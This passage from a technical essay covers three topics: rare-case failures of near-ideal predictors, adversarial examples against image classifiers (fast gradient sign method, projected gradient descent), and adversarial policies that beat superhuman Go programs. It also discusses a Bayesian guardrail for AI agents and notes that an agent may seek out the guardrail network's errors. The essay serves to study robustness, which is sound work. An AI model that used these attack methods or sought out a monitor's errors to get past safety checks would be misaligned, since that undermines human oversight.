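The resulting error is of order $\eta\,2^{K}$, where $K$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. One more bit of complexity can therefore double this error, but it adds at most 0.69 to the bound for the exact mixture.

### Good on average

The spoiled predictor would look excellent in an evaluation that averages over environments by their prior weight. Li and Teng prove that its average error exceeds the mixture's by at most $\eta\ln 2$, which is less than 0.001 here.

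The proof uses a familiar fact about means. The average squared distance from a set of numbers to any point equals their average squared distance to their own mean, plus the squared distance from the mean to that point. At every step the mixture's prediction is the mean of the environments' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities. Adding up the steps gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim w}\,S(\mu,\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim w}\,S(\mu,\xi)+S(\xi,\rho),$$

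and the last term is at most $\eta\ln 2$. The million spoiled predictions fit within this limit, because an error of 524,288 in an environment of weight $2^{-30}$ adds only about 0.0005 to the average.

Li and Teng suggest that this contrast helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks, which average over many tasks, but badly on rare tasks. Similarly, superhuman Go programs can occasionally blunder. The explanation is plausible, but the preprint doesn't test it experimentally.

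The average also limits how many environments a single predictor can fail badly in. With the same $\eta$, the environments where its predictions differ from the mixture's by a total squared gap of 500,000 or more have a combined weight of at most about 1.4 in a billion. The predictor could therefore fail this badly in any environment of weight $2^{-30}$, but in only one of them.

### When test conditions differ from training

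People often use a model on a different mix of tasks from the one it was trained on. Suppose that no environment is more than $C$ times as common in use as in training. Compared with a mixture that knows the new frequencies, the predictor's average excess error is then at most

$$\ln 2\left(\sqrt{\log_2 C}+\sqrt{C\eta}\right)^2 .$$

If $C$ is 1, no environment has become more common, and the formula gives the average-case result. If only one environment of weight $w$ remains, $C$ is $1/w$ and the formula gives the limit for that environment. The exact mixture is also at a disadvantage after a shift, because its prior weights no longer match the frequencies. With $\eta=2^{-10}$, the limits are as follows.

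| Largest increase in frequency, $C$ | Limit for the exact mixture | Limit for the near-ideal predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0007 |
| about a thousand ($2^{10}$) | 6.9 | 12 |
| about a million ($2^{20}$) | 13.9 | 922 |
| about a billion ($2^{30}$) | 20.8 | 735,000 |

A near-ideal predictor therefore tolerates moderate shifts about as well as the ideal does, but once $C\eta$ is much larger than $\log_2 C$, its limit grows almost in proportion to $C$. If an environment encountered in use had no weight in training, no finite $C$ exists, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

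The choice of reference machine also matters more. Two machines whose programs translate into each other with ten extra bits can assign prior weights that differ by a factor of about a million. In the table, the resulting penalty is at most 13.9 for the exact mixture, but the limit for the near-ideal predictor is 922.

Developers can reduce the risk by giving an important family of environments a larger share of the training data. If a family's share rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, the limit on its average excess error falls from about 922 to about 6, provided that training achieves the same $\eta$ on the new mix. This only helps with families that someone has thought to include. Li and Teng also consider training on the square of each sequence's log loss, which penalises large losses more heavily. In that case $\eta$ measures excess squared loss, and the limit for a rare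 environment grows with the square root of $\eta/w$, plus a term that grows slowly with sequence length.

### Agents that act and learners that pick one hypothesis

A predictor that guides an agent has a further problem, because the agent's choices affect which situations arise. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends the analysis to this setting. Suppose that, after the improbable opening, the agent keeps taking an action that appears in only one of 1,024 such cases in the training data. Each spoiled prediction now adds only 1/1,024 as much to the training loss, so the same $\eta$ allows about a billion of them. The rarity of the opening and the rarity of the action multiply like this only if the agent's observations have already indicated which environment it is in. If all the environments look alike until the relevant prediction, only the rarity of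 the action counts.

An agent may also never discover its error. In one of Suwandi's examples, a safe action gives a reward half the time and an alternative gives one nine times in ten, but the agent expects the alternative to give one only one time in ten. If the training data contain only the safe action, $\eta$ is zero. The agent always chooses the safe action, predicts its chance of reward perfectly and gives up 0.4 in expected reward on every choice.

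Ordinary training chooses one hypothesis instead of averaging, which can also increase the total error. *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that, at each step, scores every hypothesis by the number of bits needed to describe it plus its log loss on the data so far, then predicts with one whose score is nearly the lowest. If that score is always within a fixed number of bits of the lowest, the total error is finite. But even when the learner finds the exact minimum, the bound on total error is of order $1/w$, compared with $\log(1/w)$ for a learner that averages, and the paper gives examples where the error comes close to the $1/w$ bound.

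If a hypothesis's score only has to be within some percentage of the best, the total error can be infinite. For a noisy process, the best score keeps growing as data arrive, and so does the allowed gap. A hypothesis that is slightly wrong about every symbol can then stay within the limit forever.

### Whether training produces such predictors

These theorems show that badly flawed predictors can have a tiny $\eta$, but not that gradient descent finds them. The spoiled predictor continues a run of zeros correctly except after one opening. A network that had learned to continue runs of zeros would probably do so there too, because making an exception would require an extra mechanism that doesn't improve its predictions on the training data. Failures that result from patterns a network applies generally seem more likely than this one.

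Suwandi shows that computable predictors can have the same order of error, so the construction does not depend on the mixture being uncomputable. He builds a separate predictor for each environment and sequence length by storing its predictions in a finite table, and gives no limit on the table's size or running time. A restriction on size or on the training method could still rule such predictors out.

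It is also hard to establish that $\eta$ is small, because it is defined over the whole training distribution and a low loss on a finite training set doesn't guarantee it. Li and Teng show that the expected gap can even be infinite, because a learned predictor may give zero probability to something missing from its training data. They do bound the average squared error, with a term that shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows. However, the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. For sequences of 30 fair coin tosses that square is $2^{-60}$, so the term becomes small only after something like a billion billion training sequences. The result also assumes that test sequences are no longer than training sequences.

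The theorems are about sequence prediction and use no measure of distance between inputs, so they don't explain why a tiny change to an image can make a network get it wrong.

Li and Teng say they used AI tools to help develop and draft all of their proofs, then checked and revised them. The rare-prefix argument is short enough to check by hand.

### Carrying guarantees from the ideal to a network

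For an environment of weight $w$, the extra penalty is at most a constant times the exact mixture's own bound if the gap $\eta$ is at most $w\log_2(1/w)$. When $w$ is $2^{-30}$, this limit is about 0.00000003 bits over an entire sequence. Probably no one could verify such a small gap for a language model, because nobody knows the ideal mixture's loss on human text. Evidence about the model's performance in the particular environment would be more useful.

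Rare failures are a problem for safety proposals that begin with an exact Bayesian learner. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that keeps a set of theories that are plausible given the data. It blocks an action if the probability of harm is too high under any theory in the set. If the true theory has positive prior weight and the set is broad enough, with high probability the set's highest estimate of the probability of harm never falls below the true value.

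That guarantee assumes exact posterior probabilities. Bengio and colleagues plan to estimate them with a neural network, and they list correcting for the network's errors, including any loopholes the agent has learned to find, as an open problem. A low average loss wouldn't solve this problem, because dangerous actions may be rare in the training data and an agent that benefits from getting past the guardrail may seek out the network's errors. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) also lists efficiently approximating the Bayesian posterior, with calibrated uncertainty, as an open direction.

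The direction in which the gap is measured also matters. Training a predictor to imitate a trusted person penalises it for giving low probability to what the person does, but much less for giving a little probability to what the person never does. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a new policy can therefore be close to the imitator and infinitely far from the trusted person by the same measure. This happens if, for example, the person never takes some harmful action, but the imitator and the new policy each take it one time in a thousand. Developers commonly limit how far a language model may move from such an imitator during further training, but this limit alone doesn't keep the model close to the person.

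## Adversarial examples in image classifiers

The best-known failure of neural networks is the adversarial example, an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model get it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, note two surprising findings from the first cases, that people could not tell some of the altered photographs from the originals and that the same altered photograph often fooled several networks with different designs or different training images.

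### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues begin with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If $w$ is the list of weights, $x$ the image and $\eta$ the alteration, the new score is

$$w\cdot(x+\eta)=w\cdot x+w\cdot\eta .$$

Suppose an attacker wants to raise a linear classifier's score and can change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. The score rises most if the attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by $\epsilon$. With $n$ pixels and weights of average absolute value $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon mn$. This increase grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.

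For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose each lies between 0 and 1, every weight has size 0.01, and the attacker changes each number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The score then changes by 5.9. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the standard logistic function, this is enough to move it from 95% confidence in "cat" to 95% confidence in "not cat". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.015.

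Neural networks are not linear, but common designs behave almost linearly over short distances, which makes them easier to train. An attacker can therefore use the same method with the gradient in place of the weights. Training uses the gradient of the loss $J$ with respect to the parameters $\theta$. The attack keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels:

$$\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\bigr),$$

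where $y$ is the correct label. This is the fast gradient sign method. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time, while keeping every pixel within the allowed range.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the one-step attack on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They changed each pixel by a quarter of its range, but people can still read the altered digits because the originals are almost pure black and white. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% of the altered digits wrong. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. When they trained a similar network on attacked images with the correct labels, a method called adversarial training, the error rate under this attack fell to 17.9%.

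Linearity can't be the whole explanation, because the natural differences between classes add up across pixels too. If two classes differ by 0.5 at every pixel, an attacker has to change every pixel by 0.25 to reach the midpoint, however many pixels there are. The attack on the cat worked because the image's score was only 3, although the classifier's weights could produce scores in the hundreds. We still need to know why trained classifiers rely on signals so easy to overturn.

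### Weak signals that predict well

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the fragile patterns adversarial examples exploit are useful for classification. They altered images so that a network assigned them to the wrong class, labelled each image with that wrong class, and trained a new network on the result. The training set would have looked mislabelled to a person, but the new network learned to classify ordinary images correctly, so the alterations must have contained patterns that correlate with the classes. The researchers also built a dataset without such fragile patterns, and ordinary training on it produced a robust network.

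*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) shows mathematically how this can happen. The paper describes data with one strong feature that usually matches the label and many features that are only weakly related to it. Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and each of 10,000 weak features averages 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature gives the right answer only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the other class, a classifier that uses the average is right only 0.1% of the time.

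For data of this type, the paper proves that a standard linear classifier can have at least 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs and at most 1% under attack. Adversarial training leads the classifier to use only the strong feature, which makes it robust but less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Exact Bayesian reasoning doesn't help here. In the example with 10,000 weak features, Bayes' rule gives the weak features together about six times as much influence as the strong one, because they provide that much more evidence. Under the attack, the accuracy of an exact Bayesian classifier would also fall below 1%.

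### Features that share directions

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) look for the cause of adversarial examples in how a network represents features. The outputs of a layer with $n$ neurons can be treated as a point in $n$-dimensional space, and researchers often assume that the network represents each feature, such as fur or a curved edge, as a direction in that space. Only $n$ directions can be at right angles to one another. But if most features are absent from most images, the network can represent far more than $n$ features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

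Because features overlap, activating one slightly activates others. Ordinary images contain few features at once, so this interference stays small and the network can learn to suppress it. An attacker can make the interference large by changing many features slightly. For example, if a feature overlaps by 0.2 with each of 99 others, changing each of those by 0.05 in the right direction adds 0.99 to the first feature, almost as much as if it were fully present.

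Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstructed them. They controlled superposition by changing how often features appeared in the data, since the networks represented more features when the features were rarer. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except for a dip where the network arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had already reported that vulnerability rises with superposition in small models, but made no firm claim about how far this explains attacks in practice.

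The evidence from full-sized networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that had received different amounts of adversarial training. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct each version's internal activity from a small number of features. Reconstruction was more accurate for the more robust versions, as expected if they had less superposition. But reconstruction error is only a proxy for superposition, and nobody could reduce superposition directly in ResNet18 to check whether it became more robust. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also connects superposition to adversarial vulnerability, using toy models and public datasets.

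Superposition is compatible with the idea of useful but fragile signals, since an attack that works through interference would activate combinations of features that are useful elsewhere. An ideal learner will also use fragile signals if they are the best evidence in the data. But it has unlimited memory, so it does not need superposition, which is a way of coping with too few neurons.

### Robust rules that are hard to compute

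A third explanation is that robust classifiers exist but take too much computation to learn. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, learning one takes too much data, learning one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

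They give evidence against a shortage of data. Suppose that one of a finite set of candidate rules classifies every image correctly even under attack. A learner with unlimited computation can test every candidate on the worst alteration of each training image and choose the one with the fewest errors. To bring the error rate under attack down to $\delta$, it needs a number of examples of the order of

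$$\frac{\ln(\text{number of candidates})}{\delta}.$$

With $2^{1000}$ candidates and a target error of 1%, that is about 70,000 examples. The logarithm has the same role as the logarithm of the prior weight in the error bound for the Bayesian mixture. But this learner has an advantage over the mixture because it is given the alterations the attacker may make and directly minimises its errors on them.

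Bubeck and colleagues also construct a task where computation is the obstacle to robustness. A simple linear rule separates the two classes but fails under small alterations to the inputs. A robust rule exists, and a learner with unlimited computation can find it from a modest number of examples. This rule depends on a few hidden directions in which the classes are well separated. Those directions are hard to find with limited computation because a great many of the data's statistics match those of pure noise.

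They prove that no efficient algorithm that uses only approximate averages over the data can learn the task robustly. Gradient descent and almost every other standard learning method work this way. Exceptions include using linear algebra to solve the earlier puzzle of the hidden switches. A follow-up, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), shows that a related task is hard for every efficient algorithm if a standard assumption in cryptography is true.

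This proves that computation can be the obstacle, but the tasks are artificial. People recognise slightly altered photographs without difficulty, so there seems to be a robust rule for photographs that a brain can compute. This does not show how much computation it takes to learn such a rule.

### When the best possible classifier is vulnerable

Separating the effects of the data from those of the learning method requires realistic images for which the best possible classifier is known. Richardson and Weiss (2020) created such images in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* by fitting a statistical model to each of two classes, such as smiling and unsmiling faces, and generating new images from the models. Because they knew the probability of every image under each model, they could calculate the Bayes-optimal classifier, which chooses the more probable class. This classifier was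 close to 100% accurate on all the datasets.

Richardson and Weiss prove that this classifier can be robust or vulnerable, depending on the data. In the simplest robust case, the images of both classes vary by the same amount in every direction around their class average, and the two averages are far apart. The boundary then lies halfway between the averages, and an attacker has to move almost any image about half the distance between them to get it misclassified. This is true in any number of dimensions, which is further evidence that high dimension alone doesn't make a classifier vulnerable.

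The best classifier is vulnerable to small changes in its input if one class hardly varies in some direction while the other varies a lot. Suppose a measurement averages zero in both classes, with a standard deviation of 0.001 in the first and 1 in the second. The Bayes-optimal rule is to choose the first class when the measurement is within about 0.0037 of zero. This rule is right 99.8% of the time, but an attacker can move any correctly classified member of the first class across the boundary with a change of less than 0.004. A rule that tolerated such changes would have to ignore very good evidence about which class an input belongs to.

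One could object that the classifier has made no mistake, since an input with the altered measurement really is more likely to come from the second class. Richardson and Weiss count an attack as successful if the prediction changes. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, compares predictions with a true labelling instead. By that standard, a Bayes-optimal classifier can have adversarial examples only if the data leave out some possible inputs. A person looking at the image would probably prefer the first definition. If an invisible change makes the classifier label a man's face as a woman's, it has failed at its intended task, even if its probabilities are correct.

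The experiments used twelve datasets of faces and three of digits. Richardson and Weiss measured the size of each attack as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For faces, a value below 1.5 is almost invisible and a value of about 3 is obvious. On a version of the male and female faces with strongly unequal variation, an average change of 0.9 fooled the optimal classifier, compared with 3.3 on a version with equal variation.

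They then trained other classifiers on the fifteen datasets with equal variation, where the optimal rule is robust. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, learned accurate but vulnerable rules every time. For smiling faces, the average successful attack had size 0.86 against the convolutional network and 3.14 against the optimal classifier. More layers, more filters and up to a million training images made no significant difference. Adversarial training produced a robust network at only one of the settings tried, and that network was much less accurate.

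A kernel machine, a much older method, did better. It classifies an image by comparing it with stored training images, and the type used here gives more weight to the closest ones. Trained on the same smiling faces, it withstood changes up to an average size of 2.23. Such attack sizes are upper limits, since a better attack might succeed with a smaller change. Still, the result suggests that the networks' vulnerability on these datasets was not an unavoidable consequence of the data or the amount of computation needed. It is also evidence that fragile patterns in the data cannot explain every case, because the researchers had removed the unequal variation that makes such patterns useful to the optimal classifier.

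Results on real photographs were similar but harder to interpret. On pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, the kernel machines were more robust than the networks, but their accuracy was 7% lower on average. Nobody can calculate the optimal rule for these photographs, so accuracy and robustness may really conflict on them. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) points out that the best classifier under attack can differ considerably from the Bayes-optimal one, but *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives several examples in which their boundaries are close together.

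### Conditions that would rule out adversarial examples

The Bayes-optimal classifier is defined using the true distribution. A model that learns from a finite set of examples might instead avoid adversarial errors by making uncertain predictions on unfamiliar images. Gal and Smith (2018) use this idea in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, counting an altered image as adversarial only if the model confidently classifies the original and confidently assigns the altered version to a different class.

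Gal and Smith (2018) prove that an idealised model has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions. The model must give the same answer for any two images related by a transformation that never affects the label, such as shifting a cat to the left. It must also become unsure quickly enough as inputs move away from the training images and their transformed copies.

In the proof, the model gives the right label with certainty on every training image and every transformed copy. Its output changes continuously, so it remains confident and correct in a small region around each of these images. The second condition makes the model unsure everywhere outside those regions, so every possible input gets either the right answer or an unconfident one.

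The result depends mostly on its conditions, and the second comes close to assuming the conclusion. The proof also sets no minimum size for the regions. If they are tiny, an invisible change can turn a correct answer into "don't know". Gal and Smith would not count that as an adversarial example, but it would be enough for an attacker who only wanted to stop the classifier from working.

The first condition is easy to meet in toy problems. If the classes are two spheres with the same centre and different sizes, and rotation doesn't change the model's output, one training point from each sphere is enough. For photographs, the transformations would have to include every change of pose, lighting and background that doesn't change the object's class. Specifying them all would require solving much of the recognition problem. Gal and Smith acknowledge that identifying the transformations that matter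 in real data is very difficult, and that they haven't proved that a model meeting both conditions exists.

They tested an approximation by training a Bayesian neural network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 5,000 generated images of the digits 0, 1 and 4. An attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.1 altered 14% of the network's labels, while random noise of the same size altered 10%. For an ordinary network, the figures were 52% and 3%. But each step of the attack followed the gradient of one randomly chosen network, so the attack was probably weaker than one on the averaged prediction would be.

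### Bayesian neural networks under attack

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, gave a theoretical reason why averaging should help. Natural images occupy a thin surface within the space of possible pixel values. In the limit of unlimited data and a very large network, every parameter setting that fits the data has zero loss everywhere on this surface, so the loss has no slope along it. The loss can still slope in directions that lead off the surface, but for each network where it slopes one way, another fits the data equally well and has the opposite slope. If the prior favours neither, the slopes cancel in the average, and an attacker has no gradient to follow.

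The theorem assumes an exact posterior, a flat prior and the infinite limit. It also covers only the gradient at the data. A function can be flat at one point and steep a short distance away, so a zero gradient doesn't guarantee that a nearby image gets the same label. Carbone and colleagues expected considerable protection outside the limit too, and reported that Bayesian networks resisted attacks on MNIST. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reported greater robustness even to attacks that don't use gradients.

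In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found errors in the code behind these experiments. The attack averaged the gradients of the individual networks instead of using the gradient of the loss on their averaged prediction. Some outputs were so large that rounding turned the gradients into zeros. The code also applied the final conversion from scores to probabilities twice, which weakened the attack. Feng and colleagues fixed these errors and reran the attacks. The table gives the percentage of attacked MNIST digits that the networks classified correctly. Variational inference is one of the less computationally intensive approximations to the posterior.

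| Training method | Attack | Originally reported | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | One step | 96.0 | 11.6 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 40 steps | 97.0 | 2.2 |
| Variational inference | One step | 93.6 | 51.5 |
| Variational inference | 40 steps | 93.8 | 0.1 |

They also trained their own networks with four Bayesian methods. Under the 40-step attack on MNIST, a convolutional network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was right 0.6% of the time, compared with 1.1% for an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, three Bayesian methods that need less computation scored between 4.2% and 5.3%, and an ordinary network scored 4.7%. These experiments used only images, although adversarial examples also cause failures in language tasks.

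A Bayesian network could still be useful if its uncertainty were high on the images it misclassified. Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, removed the most uncertain predictions first, and averaged the accuracy on the rest. Random removal would score about 50 and perfect detection 87.5. Under an attack designed to produce confident errors, the three methods that need less computation scored between 17 and 29, because they rejected the clean images first. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the method closest to exact Bayesian inference, scored 60 on MNIST and 41 on a similar set of clothing images, so its uncertainty was more useful for detecting errors, but still unreliable.

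Feng and colleagues refute the practical claim that averaging over the parameters of an ordinary network makes it robust, but they do not dispute the theorem about the infinite limit. Their results are weaker evidence about an ideal learner, which would average over all computable rules with a very different prior.

### Scale and human performance

Adversarial training has made image classifiers more robust over time. Bubeck and colleagues noted in 2018 that the best defence was less than 50% accurate on CIFAR-10 even under very small changes to the images. In 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues raised the record from 71.1% to 73.7% against a standard set of strong attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255 (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*). Their network was 93.7% accurate on unaltered images, a few points below the best ordinary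 classifiers.

To find out whether scale would close the gap, they trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images, and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% accuracy under attack, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which they estimate would take 25,000 of the advanced chips of the time 3,000 years. They extrapolated over many orders of magnitude from one family of networks and one training method, so a better method could make the estimate irrelevant. The result does suggest that simply making those networks larger was not a practical solution.

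The 90% limit was partly due to a fault in the test. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 altered images that their best network had misclassified. Their average accuracy on the full test would be 90.5%, assuming that people would classify all the other altered images correctly. The researchers judged 727 of the misclassified images invalid. In some, the attack had made the original object unrecognisable. In others, it had produced a clear picture of something else, and people and the network gave the same answer, which the test counted as wrong. When the researchers removed the invalid images, the network's score rose to 79.5% and the estimate for people rose to 96.5%.

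Three team members are a very small sample, and the attacks were designed to fool the network, not them. The result still fits what Richardson and Weiss found for robust optimal classifiers, which an attacker can fool only by visibly changing the picture. The result also means no classifier should score 100% on this test, because some of the labels no longer describe the images.

### What an ideal learner would do

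An ideal learner would be vulnerable to adversarial examples if the most accurate rule for the data was vulnerable to them. In the cases with 10,000 weak features and with unequal variation, more data would bring a Bayesian mixture closer to the Bayes-optimal rule, which is vulnerable. The learner would need adversarial examples in its data, or a goal that penalises vulnerability to them, to avoid this failure.

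An idealised learner would eventually avoid the failure if it kept receiving attacked images with their correct labels. Suppose the learner predicts only the labels, and some rule that is always right has a program of $K$ bits and a prior weight of $2^{-K}$. The rule has zero log loss, so the learner's total log loss is at most $K$ bits. This bound holds for every sequence, including one chosen by an attacker who studies the learner's predictions. Each time the learner gives the correct label a probability of 1/2 or less, it loses at least one bit, so it can do so at most $K$ times. $K$ could be very large for photographs, but it is finite. Adversarial training also supplies attacked images with correct labels, yet the networks of 2024 still failed on many images that people could recognise. These remaining failures probably come from limits on the networks and their training.

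The theory doesn't resolve the usual case, in which a classifier is trained only on ordinary images and then attacked, because the training process almost never produces the altered images. If a robust rule and a fragile one agree on every ordinary photograph, the choice between them depends only on the prior.

An ideal learner that also predicts the images themselves would probably be robust on Richardson and Weiss's datasets with equal variation. It would have strong evidence about the models that generated the images, and a program that used those models to classify ordinary images but made exceptions for slightly altered ones would be longer and so get less weight. For real photographs, nobody knows whether the shortest programs that label them correctly rely on the shapes people see or on faint patterns that predict the label just as well.

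## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak strategies

The rules of Go determine which moves are best in every position, whereas it's often unclear which rule a classifier of photographs should have learned. Go is also adversarial, so perfect play is robust by definition and skill need not conflict with robustness. The strongest programs play far better than any person, yet they lose most of their games to certain opponents that amateurs can beat.

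In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a group, and the opponent captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

### How KataGo chooses a move

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search then builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. On its way down the tree, it follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

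$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(c)} .$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average of the network's estimates for the positions explored after $c$, and $P(c)$ is the network's probability for that move. $n(c)$ is the number of times the search has tried $c$, and $N$ is the total for all moves from this position. The constant $\alpha$ controls how much the search explores. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side. Go programmers measure search in visits, which are trips down the tree. When the visits run out, KataGo favours the most visited move.

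KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training moves the network's move probabilities towards the search's visit counts, and its estimated chance of winning towards the result of the game. Wang and colleagues estimated that the best network of 2022 played like a weak professional without search and was superhuman with more than 128 visits per move.

### An opponent trained against a frozen copy

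The adversary was a similar program with a much smaller network, which started from random parameters. It played about a million games against copies of KataGo whose parameters stayed fixed, and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win. Its training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

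The first adversary exploited a technicality. It induced KataGo, which was playing without search, to end the game by passing while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass while it still had useful moves and trained another adversary, which found what is now called the cyclic attack.

In a typical cyclic attack, KataGo surrounds a small adversary group that looks doomed, and the surrounding stones join into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save it by capturing the small group inside, which usually has few empty points next to it, but plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the last empty point beside the ring and captures all of it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

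KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this adversary, even when using 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which it plays well beyond human strength. Amateurs beat the same adversary, so it can't have won through general skill.

Other superhuman programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. People adapted better than the adversary did. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer assistance. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to win. Others have since used cyclic attacks to beat several more programs.

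### Why self-play left the flaw in place

Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like Go means a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In practice, KataGo searches only a tiny part of the game during training and learns mostly from positions that two copies of it tend to reach, so it can still have weaknesses after playing tens of millions of games against itself.

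In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post about later attempts to defend KataGo, one of the program's developers explains that rings are rare in self-play. The network learns about ordinary fights between large groups, but too little of this carries over to rings. An adversary also needs to find only one kind of ring that KataGo misjudges, and there are many kinds, which differ in size, in the empty space they enclose, in the state of the group inside and in how many moves each side needs to capture the other.

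The network's internal activity supports the idea that it has learned a faulty rule about rings. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed a ring in one of them. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 a few components responded very differently. When KataGo's developers later trained the network on cyclic positions, the same components changed in a similar way.

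Li and Teng's theorem allows this pattern of high average skill and terrible play in rare situations, although nobody has shown that KataGo's average play is close to ideal.

### Three attempts to fix it

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each one.

The first was already part of KataGo's own training. From December 2022, its developers started a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The resulting networks learned to beat the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary further against the December 2023 network, the adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

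They also found a different weakness, which the "gift" attack exploits. Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position. KataGo would needlessly let the adversary capture two stones, and this rule then stopped it from capturing one back, which allowed the adversary to rescue a group that had seemed dead. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits. The developer thinks KataGo makes this mistake because the same shape is common and harmless in ordinary games, where the rule against repetition almost never matters. The network's outputs for these positions do not change when it is given a different version of the rule.

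KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training. By May 2024, the gift adversary lost all 200 games, and the cyclic adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which won 75% of games against the improved network at 4,096 visits. Training this adversary and the earlier ones it was built from took 9% as much computation as training KataGo.

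The second defence had nine rounds. In each, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final version won all but a few games against the adversaries it had trained against. The researchers then took an early adversary that had not been part of the nine rounds and trained it against this final version. It learned another way to capture a ring and won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it beat. The variants look much the same to a person, and anyone who knows how to stop one can almost certainly stop them all.

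The third defence changed the network's design. Every program known to be vulnerable probably used a convolutional network, and KataGo's developer had suggested that the small filters in such a network might lead it to learn a local rule that fails on large groups. In the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the researchers had reported that larger filters didn't help, but they had trained the networks with those filters on old KataGo games, which could have passed on the flaw.

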